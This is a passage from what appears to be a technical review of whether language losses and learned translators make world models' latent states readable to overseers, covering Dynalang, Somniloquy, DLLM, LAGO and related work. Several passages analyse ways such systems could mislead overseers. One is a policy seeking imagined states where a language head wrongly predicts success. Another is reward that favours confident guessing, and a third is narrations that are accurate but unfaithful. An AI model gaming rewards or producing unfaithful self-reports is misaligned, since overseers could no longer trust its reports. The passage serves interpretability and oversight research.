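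The 82% measures accuracy, and the training method may have made the translator less faithful. Wu and colleagues trained it on imagined states paired with sentences describing what happened in the recording. When the two differed, as with the closed hallway door, training rewarded the translator for guessing what happened in the recording. They attribute their system's main failures to imprecise predictions by the world model, and in those cases an accurate narration differs from a faithful one.

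Wu and colleagues used the narrations to choose the robot's actions. A separate policy, trained by imitation, generated 100 plans, and a clustering step reduced these to six. The language model narrated the predicted outcome of each plan and then picked the one that best suited the instruction. Over 20 trials per task, success rates rose from 10–30% to 70–80%. A classifier that used the latent states directly, without text, did equally well. The text helped when the instruction changed, for example to say that the cup's handle was covered in oil. The classifier then succeeded in 0–20% of trials, and the narrating system in 60–80%.

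The policy proposes six plans without ever reading the world model's latent state. A second system then chooses one of them based on forecasts of what each plan would do, and the text describes those forecasts. An overseer who reads the text learns why the second system chose that plan, but not why the policy proposed those six.

### A world model that leaves out the objects

Both successes involve a model that predicts images. Some newer world models, called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), skip the image and predict only the next latent vector. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues report in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (October 2026) that this design can fail badly. They worked with LeWM, a JEPA model with no learned policy. Instead, a planner tries out many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted states come closest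 to a goal state.

LeWM solves 98% of trials on PushT, a standard task with one large T-shaped block. Strohm and colleagues built a benchmark called SLIM, in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. On SLIM, LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. They also trained probes to recover positions from its latent state. In a simulated scene 512 pixels wide, the average error was 163 pixels for the disc and 168 for the objects. Always predicting the average position gives an error of about 165 pixels, so the latent state contained essentially no information about where anything was.

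The cause is that the prediction loss barely penalizes a state for leaving out the disc and the objects. Under random actions, only 0.37% of the image changes per prediction step on SLIM, against 0.64% on PushT, so a state that leaves them out gives nearly the same predictions as one that includes them. LeWM's training includes a term that stops all states from becoming identical, but that term doesn't determine which differences the states keep. Strohm and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the simulator. Doubling the objects' radius left the changing share of the image almost the same, and the model still failed every trial. Lighter objects and a larger, faster disc raised the share to 1.10% and then 1.65%, and the unmodified model's success rate rose to 10% and then 53%.

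They fixed this with an auxiliary loss that uses no language. A small head takes two successive latent states and predicts the action between them. With this loss, the probe's error fell to 8.5 pixels for the disc and 15.1 for the objects, and success rose from 0.3% to 35%. When the head's gradient reached only the predictor and not the encoder, success stayed at 1%. When the actions were shuffled, so that the head had nothing to learn, success was 0.2%. Replacing the action head with a decoder for image patches left the disc's position as unreadable as before (166 pixels), so image prediction can't be assumed to fix the problem in general.

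Vakalis's model dropped a statistic of little use to its loss, and SLIM shows that a model can also drop the objects a task is about. A translator behind a stop-gradient would then have had no information about those objects to translate, and information about the hallway door could be lost in the same way. A language loss could therefore help. But the action head needs no narrator and adds under 1% to the model's parameters, so an experimenter who credits language with making objects readable should first try a similarly small addition. Strohm and colleagues note that the action doesn't determine where the objects are, and they present the recovery of the objects' positions as an empirical finding, not a guarantee.

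Once the encoder retained the objects, language could be connected to it after training. Strohm and colleagues froze the repaired model and trained a small network to turn a sentence into a goal state for the planner. When the task was only to move the disc to a named zone, the method succeeded in 53% of trials using the latent vector alone, and in 84% using the encoder's more detailed patch features. A goal image gave 100%. They also swapped the named zone with one of another colour, and the disc ended nearer the named zone in all 300 episodes. For pushing, a single sentence succeeded in only 4% to 6% of trials, compared with 17% to 30% for a goal image, but using a sentence for each stage of the push raised success to about 25%.

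### When the text contains less than the state

An agent's latent state can also be accurate when the description of it is poor. Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, in *Imagine, Don't Narrate*, a preprint from the MIT Media Lab, studied models that predict how a conversation will develop. Their test environment has known hidden variables, such as one person's trust in another, so they could compare what a model represented internally with what its text preserved. All three generative models had learned the dynamics internally, but by five steps ahead their text had lost 89% to 100% of that signal. The models were small, with 117 to 350 million parameters, and their text was the forecast itself, not the output of a translator trained to report a state. Models that write better might lose less. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from a vague or wrong sentence that the world model lacks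 the fact.

A natural language autoencoder scores a text by how much of the state it preserves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation vector h from another into a text z, and a second to turn z back into a vector ĥ, with the loss ‖h − ĥ‖². Anthropic's shorter account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no reference text to compare with. The loss comes close to a test of faithfulness, since a text that repeats the activation's mistakes helps to rebuild it. The texts preserved 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and paraphrasing them reduced this only slightly, which is evidence against a private code between the two models. But because the loss scores the text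 as a whole, a text can score well and still contain false claims. Many individual claims about the input were false, at a rate that stayed roughly flat through training. Deleting a false claim harmed the reconstruction less than deleting a true one on average, but not in every case. The method also depends partly on another model's descriptions, because training starts from summaries that model wrote, and without them some early runs produced garbled text. The method can also test whether the model uses what the text describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the text for a half-finished couplet, rebuilt the vector, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

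### What is left for a language loss to add

Training on prediction alone, then, can make much of a scene readable from an agent's latent states, including what the objects in a room are, what colour they are, often what lies beside them, and which part of a cup a gripper will grasp. This happens when getting these things wrong makes the predictions noticeably worse. Facts that barely affect the prediction loss can be lost, even when the whole task depends on them.

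Facts that involve several objects were also hard to decode. From SimCore's state, the decoder correctly answered "how many chairs are there?" 39% of the time, no better than from CPC|A's, and correctly named the object next to a given one 30% of the time. Training directly on the questions raised these accuracies only to 45% and 41%. The agent's memory or the decoder may limit how much a language gradient can improve on such facts, and adding more descriptions may not help much.

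Das and colleagues also asked only about the room, not about what the agent would do next or what its choice depended on. Wu and colleagues' narrations do cover future behaviour, but for a plan that someone gives the world model. Neither experiment would show whether the state contains what a policy's choices depend on.

The apparent benefit of a language loss can depend on the baseline. Training on the shape questions gains 92 points over the plain LSTM agent but 24 over SimCore, and neither baseline had a language gradient.

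## Dynalang: predicting language together with images and reward

Dynalang's world model receives a language gradient, unlike SimCore and the DreamerV3 model behind Wu and colleagues' robot arm. Lin and colleagues wanted agents to use more of what people tell them, much of which isn't instructions. They weren't trying to make the model's latent states readable. After hearing "I put the bowls away", a robot that is clearing up should move on to the next chore, but a robot that is serving dinner should fetch the bowls. A policy that maps sentences straight to actions has trouble learning from such statements, because the same sentence goes with different actions. In both cases, though, the robot should predict that the bowls are in the cupboard, so Dynalang learns to predict first and trains its policy inside the resulting model.

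### One image and one token per step

At each time step, Dynalang's encoder receives one video frame xₜ, one language token lₜ (a word or part of a word) and the recurrent state hₜ, and produces the sampled state zₜ. If no text is arriving, the token is padding. An eight-token sentence takes eight steps to arrive. The agent usually keeps moving during those steps, and the words don't have to match the frames they arrive with. The decoder then outputs a token along with DreamerV3's usual frame, reward and continuation flag.

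The world model's loss is the sum of six terms:

| Term | Formula | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² | 1 |
| Language | cross-entropy between l̂ₜ and lₜ | 1 |
| Reward | cross-entropy between r̂ₜ and rₜ, with rewards sorted into bins | 1 |
| Continuation | binary cross-entropy between ĉₜ and cₜ | 1 |
| Regulariser | max(1, KL[zₜ ‖ sg(ẑₜ)]) | 0.1 |
| Prediction | max(1, KL[sg(zₜ) ‖ ẑₜ]) | 0.5 |

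Here sg is a stop-gradient, and ẑₜ is the prediction of zₜ made before the model receives the frame and token. In some environments the model takes in text as vectors from T5, a pretrained language model, and the language term becomes a squared error.

The language term scores the decoder only on the token that the encoder has just received, not on upcoming words. A state can satisfy this term completely by copying the current token, which takes at most 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,100. The term gives no incentive to remember the previous word. Dynalang learns to predict the next latent state, which can then be decoded into a next token, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token directly.

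So the pressure to remember what a sentence meant, or what the agent saw before someone mentioned it, comes mainly from the KL terms. As an illustration that isn't from the paper, suppose the agent saw some plates in the kitchen of a home with three rooms, and later receives the words "the plates are in the kitchen". If the state no longer contains the plates' location and all three rooms are equally likely, the word "kitchen" carries ln 3 = 1.10 nats of surprise. The two KL terms have a combined weight of 0.6, but neither penalises the first nat. Forgetting the location therefore adds 0.66 to the loss if other surprises at that step already total at least one nat, but only 0.06 if everything else is predictable. With a translator that had to name the room, and a loss weight of 1, forgetting would add 1.10 every time. Dynalang's training favours states that retain what people will later mention,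 but probably less strongly than a dedicated translation loss would.

Lin and colleagues left DreamerV3's policy learning unchanged. Imagined rollouts use the reward and continuation predictors but not the image and language decoders. In every environment where the agent only moves and handles objects, deleting the language decoder from a trained Dynalang agent would not change its actions.

### Results with hints, manuals and route instructions

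Lin and colleagues built a grid world called HomeGrid to test how agents use language other than instructions. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. It receives tasks from a set of 38, such as finding an object or putting it in a particular bin, and earns a reward of 1 for each task it completes in a 100-step episode. Each bin opens with one of three actions, chosen at random in every episode, and a wrong action disables the bin temporarily or permanently. Objects also move at random.

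A program writes the text from templates, using the environment's true state. That makes it a narrator, except that here the agent receives the sentences as input. Apart from the task itself, there are three kinds of hint:

- descriptions of what the agent may see later ("the plates are in the kitchen")
- the correct action for opening a bin
- corrections ("no, turn around"), sent when the agent has moved further from its goal.

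Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with the task alone. Lin and colleagues compared it with R2D2 and IMPALA, two agents without world models. R2D2 learned to use tasks and corrections, which are closely tied to reward, but its score fell as the language became more varied. IMPALA hardly learned the task. Dynalang also beat both when all three received only the task, so some of its lead did not come from hints.

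The HomeGrid results come from two training runs per method, too few to learn much about how scores vary between runs. Dynalang also has 281 million parameters, while R2D2 has 27 million and IMPALA has 10 million. Enlarging the baselines to about 35 million parameters didn't improve their performance, but nobody tested them near Dynalang's size.

In Messenger, an existing benchmark, the agent has to collect a message from one character and deliver it to another while avoiding enemies. Each game has its own manual, which describes each character's role and movement ("the plane fleeing from you has the classified report"). Dynalang was the only method to reach a non-trivial score on the hardest of the three stages, again with two runs. It beat EMMA, an agent designed for this benchmark.

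These curves show performance on training games. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang with its published code and settings and tested it on unseen games. They report win rates of 0.03 to 0.04 over five runs, but their table gives the other methods in percent, so it isn't clear whether this means 3% or 0.03%. They suggest that Dynalang fails because it has no explicit mechanism for linking each sentence to a character. That may be part of the reason, but it can't fully explain the result on the easiest stage, where three motionless characters stand two steps away and an agent that walked to one of them at random would win about a third of its games. The retrained agent may also be avoiding all the characters, or something may have gone wrong in the test.

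VLN-CE uses scans of real homes and 10,819 instructions written by people, such as "Exit the bedroom, go straight down the hallway". Dynalang (three runs) followed significantly more of the instructions than R2D2 (two runs). Lin and colleagues say it isn't yet competitive with specialised methods, many of which learn from expert demonstrations.

The comparison that best isolates the world model's contribution is on Messenger's first stage, where Lin and colleagues tried six other ways of giving DreamerV3 the manual. In one, the world model handled only images, and a separate network passed a summary of the text directly to the policy. Others fed in whole sentences or combined images and text through T5. All six did worse than Dynalang's method of feeding in one frame and one token per step. Since the underlying agent was the same each time, sharing one latent state between text and images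 seems to help the policy.

Dynalang can also learn from text alone. Lin and colleagues set images and actions to zero and trained only the language and prediction terms. In their conference slides, they call the result a "(Latent-space) Language Model". They pretrained one version on game manuals and another on TinyStories, a collection of two million short children's stories written by GPT-4, and then trained both on Messenger's second stage. Without pretraining, an agent that had to learn its vocabulary from scratch did worse than one with T5's word vectors. Pretraining on a small amount of text from the manuals closed much of this gap, and the agent pretrained on TinyStories did better than the T5 version.

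### Text that comes out of the latent states

Dynalang's decoder can turn any latent state into a token, but for most states that token would give an overseer very little information. HomeGrid repeats the task instruction every 20 steps and often sends no text, so a free-running rollout should produce mostly padding and instructions.

Lin and colleagues prompted the model to complete a description of something the agent had seen. The agent had seen plates on a counter at step 30. Given the words "the plates are in the", the model's most likely next token was "kitchen". The agent had learned the location from an image, not from text, and its latent state retained it until the prompt, which is what one would want from a readable world model. But this is one example in a figure, and with three rooms, a random guess would be right a third of the time. The paper doesn't report accuracy over many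 such completions, though the test would take little compute.

The example also gives only the top token. Each HomeGrid object has a 5% chance of moving at every step, so one that the agent last saw 30 steps ago has only about a 21% chance of having stayed in place. A good world model's prediction of where it is should therefore be quite uncertain. The model's probabilities for the three room words would show this uncertainty, and so give more information about the state than the word "kitchen" alone.

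Prompting the model this way also changes the latent state before anyone reads it, because the supplied words enter through the encoder like any other observation. This may be harmless in HomeGrid. But suppose people in a real house mention the hallway door only to complain that it is shut. The words "the hallway door is" are then evidence of a shut door, and the model will continue with "shut" even if its state represented an open door a moment earlier. An experimenter can avoid affecting the agent's behaviour by prompting a copy of the state and then discarding it, but the answer still describes the altered copy.

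Predictions of HomeGrid's corrections would reveal more about the agent itself. The program sends "no, turn around" when the agent is moving away from its goal. If the model assigns a high probability to those words in an imagined rollout, it is predicting that the policy's route is wrong. Lin and colleagues don't report any such predictions.

LangRoom is a room with an object in each corner. The objects' positions are fixed and their colours are random. The environment sends a question such as "what color is the ball?", stays silent for a random time, and then supplies the answer ("it is blue"). At each step the agent can move and output one token. It earns 1 for producing the colour word at the same step as the environment, loses 0.1 for a wrong colour at that step, and loses 0.01 for speaking at any other time. It sees only part of the room, so it has to go and look at the object before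 answering. This ability was measured, unlike the sentence about the plates. The agent's accuracy rose during training, and Lin and colleagues show a trained agent walking to the ball's corner and answering correctly.

The answers are actions, though, which the policy chooses because they earn reward, and the reward scheme doesn't train it to admit ignorance. A guess that is right with probability p earns p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, which is more than silence earns whenever p is above 1/11. LangRoom's vocabulary has 15 tokens, of which at most six can be colours once the question words and object names are excluded. Guessing a colour at random therefore earns at least 0.08 per question on average. An agent that hasn't looked at the ball will earn more by naming a colour than by staying silent, and its answer will look just like one based on observation.

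With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the agent failed to learn from reward alone. Lin and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the policy's loss:

KL[π(lₜ | hₜ, zₜ) ‖ sg(p(l̂ₜ₊₁ | ĥₜ₊₁, ẑₜ₊₁))]

The first distribution is the policy's choice of a token to output, and the second is the world model's prediction of the next token the agent will receive. The term pulls the agent's speech towards that prediction, and the stop-gradient keeps the term from changing the world model. With this term, the agent did as well as one with 15 tokens. Dynalang's language predictions act directly on the policy only through this term.

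The term works well in LangRoom because the environment always supplies the true answer, so the most likely next word is the correct one. In a home where people often say polite or mistaken things, it would pull the robot's answers towards such statements. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator has the same fault, since it reports what a person would conclude.

The version of Dynalang pretrained on TinyStories can continue a text. Lin and colleagues show five ten-token continuations for each of ten openings. One matches the original story exactly ("asked, 'Why are you sad, Tom?'"), and several others are fluent. Many are garbled, such as "She was placing, she saw a", or contain non-words such as "askede". They report no measure of quality, and they note that the model was never trained directly on next-token prediction.

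Two features of the design probably contribute to this. First, the prediction term stops improving the forecast once the gap is below 1 nat, which is still a large gap for a single token. Second, DreamerV3's predictor samples the variables that make up z independently of each other. If the next word could be "ball" or "rock", a sample can combine parts of the codes for both, and the decoder has to produce a token from the mixture. This second problem would affect descriptions of imagined rollouts in general. They would be least reliable where the model assigns substantial probability to several futures, which is often where an overseer most needs them. The problem largely disappears when real observations arrive, because the encoder then supplies a definite z.

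The image decoder provides some of the better evidence about what the states represent. After the agent received text placing some papers and a bottle in the living room, Lin and colleagues ran the world model forward twice with the same task and actions. In one rollout, the decoded frames showed the papers on the table, and the model predicted a reward for picking up the object. In the other, the bottle was on the table and the model predicted no reward. The text had changed what the model predicted it would see, the model could predict either object on the table, and its predicted images and rewards agreed. A test of faithfulness needs this kind of second readout of the states, but the evidence is again a single illustrated case.

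### Whether the policy acts on the language

The policy clearly uses some information from text. In HomeGrid, only the instruction specifies which of the 38 tasks the agent should do, so an agent that ignored it could score only by luck. The hints are further evidence, because how to open a bin changes from episode to episode, and an agent told the right way can skip the trial and error.

But hints could also raise the score by improving the latent states. The world model has to encode and predict every hint, so training with hints may produce better latent states even if the policy ignores a particular hint when it acts. One could separate the two effects by withholding hints from an agent trained with them, or by giving it false ones. If falsely telling the agent "the bottle is in the kitchen" makes it go there, it is acting on the sentence. Lin and colleagues report no such test, and they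 don't edit the latent state to see whether the agent's actions change.

Even a false hint would show only that the sentence influences the policy, because the actor and the language decoder could still read separate copies of the bottle's location.

Most of Dynalang's results concern language as an input. Two bear on its use as a training target, and they support different conclusions.

The pretraining result suggests that learning to predict text helps the agent. The agents with and without TinyStories pretraining read the same manuals during the game and differed only in whether the world model had already learned to encode and predict text. The pretraining involved no images, actions or rewards, yet it improved the policy. The simplest explanation is that the model had already learned word meanings and sentence structure, which would help it read manuals without making its states any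 easier to describe.

The other result comes from a small experiment with R2D2 in an appendix. Lin and colleagues added a linear layer that had to reconstruct the current image and token from the agent's memory vector, gave this reconstruction loss a weight of 1, and found that it "did not meaningfully change performance". This is the closest the paper comes to adding a language loss to an otherwise unchanged agent. But the loss combined images with text, and it covered only the current observation, which an agent can store without remembering or understanding anything. A loss on future text, or on descriptions of the whole situation, could have a different effect. Lin and colleagues also did not test whether the loss made the memory vector easier to describe.

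The Dynalang experiments don't include a version of the agent that reads all the text but has no language term in its loss. If that version scored as well, the language input alone would explain the benefit.

### Turning predicted language into reward

Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, built an agent called DLLM that also predicts language, but as sentence vectors. At each step, a captioning program describes what has just changed, and a pretrained network turns the sentence into a vector u. DLLM's encoder receives u along with the image, and its decoder learns to predict both. To read a predicted vector û, one would have to find the known sentence with the most similar vector.

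Every 10 or 20 steps, a large language model (GPT-4 in most experiments) reads a description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, which also become vectors g. While the policy trains in an imagined rollout, DLLM compares each predicted description with each goal:

w = cos(û, g) if cos(û, g) > M, and 0 otherwise.

The first time a goal's similarity exceeds the threshold M, the agent receives an extra reward proportional to w. The reward is smaller for goals that have come up often, so the agent doesn't keep repeating easy ones.

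This lets the language head shape behaviour directly, because the policy is rewarded for reaching states from which the head predicts a description like "collect iron". After training, the actor again reads only the latent state, as in Dynalang. An actor that earns reward from the head's output may learn to seek out imagined states where the head wrongly predicts success, and the text would then be least accurate in the states that the policy prefers. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this risk, but they do mention that the large language model may suggest unreasonable goals.

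Their comparison with Dynalang is informative because they gave Dynalang the same language, including GPT-4's goals. Crafter is a simplified 2D version of Minecraft where an agent's score depends on how many of 22 achievements it unlocks and how reliably.

| Agent | Language | Crafter score, 1M steps | Minecraft reward, 100M steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | none | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
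| Dynalang | read and predicted | 16.4 ± 1.7 | 8.9 ± 0.4 |
| DLLM (GPT-4) | read, predicted and rewarded | 26.4 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 0.3 |

Reading and predicting language added about two points in Crafter, close to the spread between runs, and nothing in Minecraft. Most of the improvement came with the extra reward. This is consistent with the HomeGrid results, because the hints there contained facts that the agent would otherwise have had to discover. A caption of what has just changed mostly repeats what the agent can see. The comparison may be a little unfair to Dynalang, because Liu and colleagues fed it whole sentences as single vectors, which Lin and colleagues had found works less well than one token at a time. Still, the results suggest that a policy gains little from predicting language unless the language contains something new or affects the reward.

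### Agents that only read

Nguyen and Lee's own agent, LED-WM, also builds on DreamerV3, but it uses language only as an input. A frozen T5 network encodes each sentence of a Messenger manual, and an attention mechanism matches each character on the grid with the sentences that fit its symbol and movements. The world model then predicts, several steps ahead, the rewards and whether the game continues. Nguyen and Lee removed the decoder that reconstructs observations because they found the decoder made the policy generalise worse to new games.

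| Win rate on unseen Messenger games | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LED-WM | 100% | 52% | 35% |
| CRL (no world model) | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| EMMA, trained stage by stage | 88% | 95% | 22% |

The perfect score on the first stage is better evidence that a policy uses language than anything in the Dynalang paper. Two games can have identical grids but different manuals, and only the manual specifies whether the plane is a messenger or an enemy, so an agent that wins every unseen game must be acting on the text. LED-WM falls well behind the other two methods on the second stage, where the training games always have one character that chases, one that flees and one that stands still, but the test games mix these behaviours differently.

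LED-WM therefore takes language as input but has no language loss and produces no text. Getting descriptions would require training a separate translator on its latent states. The attention weights still give partial information about the model, since they show which sentence the encoder has matched with which character. If they link the plane to "the plane is an enemy", an overseer has some idea of how the model will treat the plane, but the weights alone don't show what the later layers do with the match.

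Nguyen and Lee found that the policy was worse with the decoder they removed, which reconstructs the observed game and so forces the state to retain more than rewards require. A built-in language loss also forces the state to retain more, so it might hurt the policy too, although their finding isn't directly about text.

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, also use language only as input. Their system, LAGO, is a JEPA model with a planner and no learned policy. Its latent states come from a frozen image network, so no training signal, including language, can change what they contain. Given an action, LAGO's predictor predicts the next latent state. Given an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon" and a number ρ between 0 and 1, the same predictor predicts the latent state the agent should be in when it is that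 fraction of the way through the task. The loss for this second prediction is ‖z̃_ρ − z_ρ‖², where z_ρ is the state at that point in a recorded demonstration. LAGO therefore maps text to latent states, which is the reverse of what a translator does.

At every step, LAGO predicts five of these subgoals and searches for actions whose predicted states pass close to them, giving more weight to the earlier ones. In Kingdom, a grid world with water that ends the episode, it reached goals 10 steps away in 84% of trials. A policy that directly imitated the same demonstrations did so in 30%.

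Barbeau and colleagues also replaced the predicted subgoals with correct ones, computed from the true shortest path. In Kingdom, this made little difference for goals 2 or 6 steps away, but it raised success for goals 10 or more steps away, and the gain grew with distance. They did this to find the source of LAGO's errors, but the swap is also a kind of intervention missing from the Dynalang experiments. It changes only the latent content that came from language, and this changes the outcome.

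Training on instructions also seems to have made the predictor better at predicting the effects of actions. When both were given correct subgoals, LAGO's predictor reached goals 14 steps away in 76% of trials, compared with 46% for a model of the same design trained only to predict the effects of actions. For goals 18 steps away, the rates were 39% and 15%. So language can improve a world model's predictions even when the model doesn't generate any text.

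LAGO's subgoals are vectors that people can't read, but they lie in the same space as the latent states, so a translator trained on ordinary states might also describe where the agent is heading. Barbeau and colleagues didn't try this. The two-copies problem would be less severe here than in a Dreamer-type agent, because the planner scores actions by comparing every component of the predicted state with the subgoal, whereas a learned actor can ignore any component. A component of the subgoal could still have no effect on the chosen actions if the agent can't change the corresponding component of the predicted state.

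## Somniloquy: a translator trained together with the world model

Barker and Leonetti built Somniloquy by adding a translator to DreamerV3. They compared two versions that differ only in whether a stop-gradient blocks the translator's gradient from flowing into the world model. This makes Somniloquy the most direct test of whether a language loss changes what people can read from a Dreamer agent's latent states and how well the agent acts. Lin and colleagues never tested a Dynalang agent that reads text without having to predict it, so their results don't isolate the effect of a language loss.

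### From latent states to sentences

As the agent acts, it stores observations, actions and rewards for later training, as in ordinary Dreamer, and the simulator adds its true state at every step. Training the translator then takes four steps:

1. The world model computes latent states for a stretch of stored experience, and the program cuts them into short sequences.
2. A rule-based narrator, written for that environment, reads the simulator's true states for the same steps and prints one description of the whole sequence.
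3. A transformer encoder turns the latent states into a sequence of vectors, and a transformer decoder predicts the description from them, one word at a time.
4. The translation loss adds up the decoder's cross-entropy over all the words.

The translation loss has a weight β of 10, which makes it about as large as the loss for reconstructing observations. Barker and Leonetti leave other weights to future work. In the earlier example of the two-copies problem, a translator that recovers the state of the hallway door with 98% reliability has a loss of 0.098 nats. With a weight of 10, that adds 0.98 to the total loss, while a clean second copy in z still adds at most 0.069. Training therefore strongly favors a world model that stores narrated facts in whatever form suits the translator, whether or not the actor reads them in that form.

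The translator reads a whole sequence of states at once, so it can report a fact that only one of them contains. If the robot passes the hallway door at step 12, the translator can mention the door even if the states at steps 1 to 11 contain nothing about it. A good translation therefore shows that the sequence as a whole can be described, but not that each state can be.

The translator is trained on latent states from real observations, but in use it translates an imagined rollout of 16 steps. The text may be worse there, because imagined states can differ from the ones in training. It is still probably more faithful than the text in Wu and colleagues' system, because that system's translator was rewarded for correcting the world model's forecasts, and Somniloquy's is not trained to do so.

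### Cutting the gradient

Barker and Leonetti tested both versions in three environments, with five training runs each. In Crafter, they used the same generated world for every episode of a run. In AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of homes, the agent works in a kitchen and earns a reward the first time it picks up each object. The third environment is a grid world where the agent tries to reach a goal and teleporters send it to one of several places at random.

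| Environment | Translation | Return when the gradient flows, compared with the stop-gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crafter | High throughout training, and similar in both versions | No significant difference |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | Good, but lower and more variable during training, and perhaps slightly worse when the gradient flows | Appears higher and more consistent |
| Teleporter grid | Somewhat accurate estimates of where the teleporters lead | Varies less between runs |

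The translator did about as well when a stop-gradient kept its loss from changing the world model. States trained only on Dreamer's own losses evidently contained most of what these narrators mention, in a form a transformer could read. This agrees with the results from SimCore and from Wu and colleagues' frozen model. It also counts against the main reason for adding a language loss, at least in these environments.

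The environments may have made translation too easy, though. When Crafter's world is the same in every episode, a translator that can infer the agent's location can describe what lies nearby using what it memorized in training. The narrators also describe the agent's interactions with its surroundings, and many of these, such as picking something up, change the image. If a language loss mainly helps with facts that the other losses barely reward, such as the hallway door, a score averaged over whole descriptions would hardly improve, because few of the words describe such facts.

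The language loss may have increased return, but there were only five runs, and Barker and Leonetti say only that there "appears" to be a gain in the kitchen. Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the policy uses the described content. The translator can affect the policy only by changing the world model. That change could give the actor a more useful latent state. It could also make the imagined rollouts and predicted rewards more accurate, which would improve the actor's training even if the actor doesn't use anything the narrator mentions.

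It doesn't show that words were necessary either. The narrator gives the world model information from the simulator's true state, such as which object is a cup, that the agent's observations may leave ambiguous. A head that predicted the same facts as category labels might help just as much. When Strohm and colleagues shuffled the actions that their extra head had to predict, the benefit disappeared. Shuffling Somniloquy's descriptions between sequences would similarly show whether the content of the text matters or whether any extra loss of that size stabilizes training.

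### What BLEU-4 measures

Barker and Leonetti score translations in the two deterministic environments with BLEU-4, a standard measure in machine translation. It counts runs of words that the translation shares with a reference. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the fraction of the translation's n-word runs that also occur in the reference. The score is

BLEU-4 = B · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise. Identical sentences score 1.

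A narrator that fills in templates can inflate this score. If it prints "I will carry the wine to the living room and the hallway door is open", only two of the 15 words, "living" and "open", vary between situations.

| Error in the translation | BLEU-4 |
| --- | --- |
| none | 1.00 |
| "closed" instead of "open" | 0.93 |
| "dining room" instead of "living room" | 0.80 |
| both | 0.72 |

A translator that has learned the template but nothing about the situation never scores below 0.72 here. The penalty for a wrong word also depends on its position, because an error at the end breaks fewer runs of matching words than one in the middle. Getting the door wrong therefore lowers the score less than getting the destination wrong, even though the door decides the robot's route.

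The inflation also affects the comparison between the two versions. Suppose one translator is right about the door 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and both get everything else right. Their average scores would be 0.99 and 0.97. Two versions of Somniloquy with nearly the same BLEU-4 could therefore differ a lot in how often they report a particular fact correctly.

Barker and Leonetti tried a wide range of other translation metrics and found only small differences, but these metrics also mostly reward shared wording. A baseline would help more. Das and colleagues measured how well their decoder could guess from the question alone, and the equivalent here would be to give the translator latent states from the wrong moment. One could also score each fact separately, which should be easy because a program wrote the reference sentences and another program can recover the facts from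 them.

The teleporter grid needed a different measure, because a perfect forecast can still name the wrong destination. Barker and Leonetti translate 30 imagined rollouts from the same starting state, count how often the texts send the agent to each destination, and compare these frequencies with the true probabilities. The total variation distance between them is

TVD = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the true probability of destination i and qᵢ is its frequency in the texts. It is 0 when the two match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. This measures a fact and ignores phrasing, which is an improvement on BLEU-4. Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the remaining distance comes from the world model or the translator. Some of it may come from neither. If a teleporter had four equally likely destinations, 30 samples from a perfect system would still give an average distance of about 0.13.

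Matching frequencies don't show that each text fits its own rollout. A translator that picked destinations at random, with the right probabilities, would match the frequencies as well as one that read the destinations from the latent states. Telling the two apart would require comparing each text with a second readout of the same rollout, such as the decoded final observation.

### A wrong model or a wrong translation

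To compute BLEU-4, Barker and Leonetti translate a 16-step plan, carry the plan out in the simulator, and have the narrator describe what happened. They then compare the two texts. The score measures the accuracy of a forecast that the world model and the translator produce together. They acknowledge that they can't tell from a mismatch which of the two was wrong.

Suppose the kitchen agent's imagined rollout represents it picking up a mug.

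| The text | What happens | Score | Is the text faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I will pick up the mug" | It picks up the mug | High | Yes |
| "I will pick up the mug" | The mug is out of reach, and it picks up nothing | Low | Yes |
| "I will pick up the bowl" | It picks up the mug | Low | No |
| "I will pick up the bowl" | It picks up the bowl | High | No |

The score doesn't distinguish errors in the world model from errors in the translation. In the second row the world model is wrong and the translation describes its state accurately, as in the earlier case of the closed hallway door. In the third row the world model is right and the error is in the translation.

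The last row is a worse problem for inferring faithfulness from a high score, because the two errors cancel. This should be rare in Somniloquy, since its translator was not trained to correct bad rollouts. If translations are accurate across many varied plans, the world model and the translator are most likely both mostly right. The harder cases are the unusual ones, where the model's forecast is wrong and the translator describes what normally happens.

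One can separate the two sources of error fairly easily by carrying out the plan, encoding the real observations into latent states, and translating those as well. If this text is right and the text from the imagined rollout was wrong, the error probably came from the world model's forecast. If both are wrong in the same way, the translator may be at fault, or the encoder may have dropped a fact. Wu and colleagues' comparison of this sort gave 85% for encoded states and 82% for imagined ones, which suggests that forecasting errors reduce their system's accuracy only slightly.

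The procedure also takes the planned actions as given and tests whether the predicted consequences follow from them. A Dreamer agent doesn't follow a stored plan, so it may depart from the announced one as soon as it observes something unexpected. An overseer who read "I will go through the hallway" would need to know how often the agent does this, which the BLEU-4 score doesn't measure.

These scores also don't show what the policy responds to. Barker and Leonetti don't edit latent states to see whether the agent's actions change. They distinguish translations of what the agent will do from explanations of why it will do it, and they claim to provide only translations.

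### Turning a sentence into a reward

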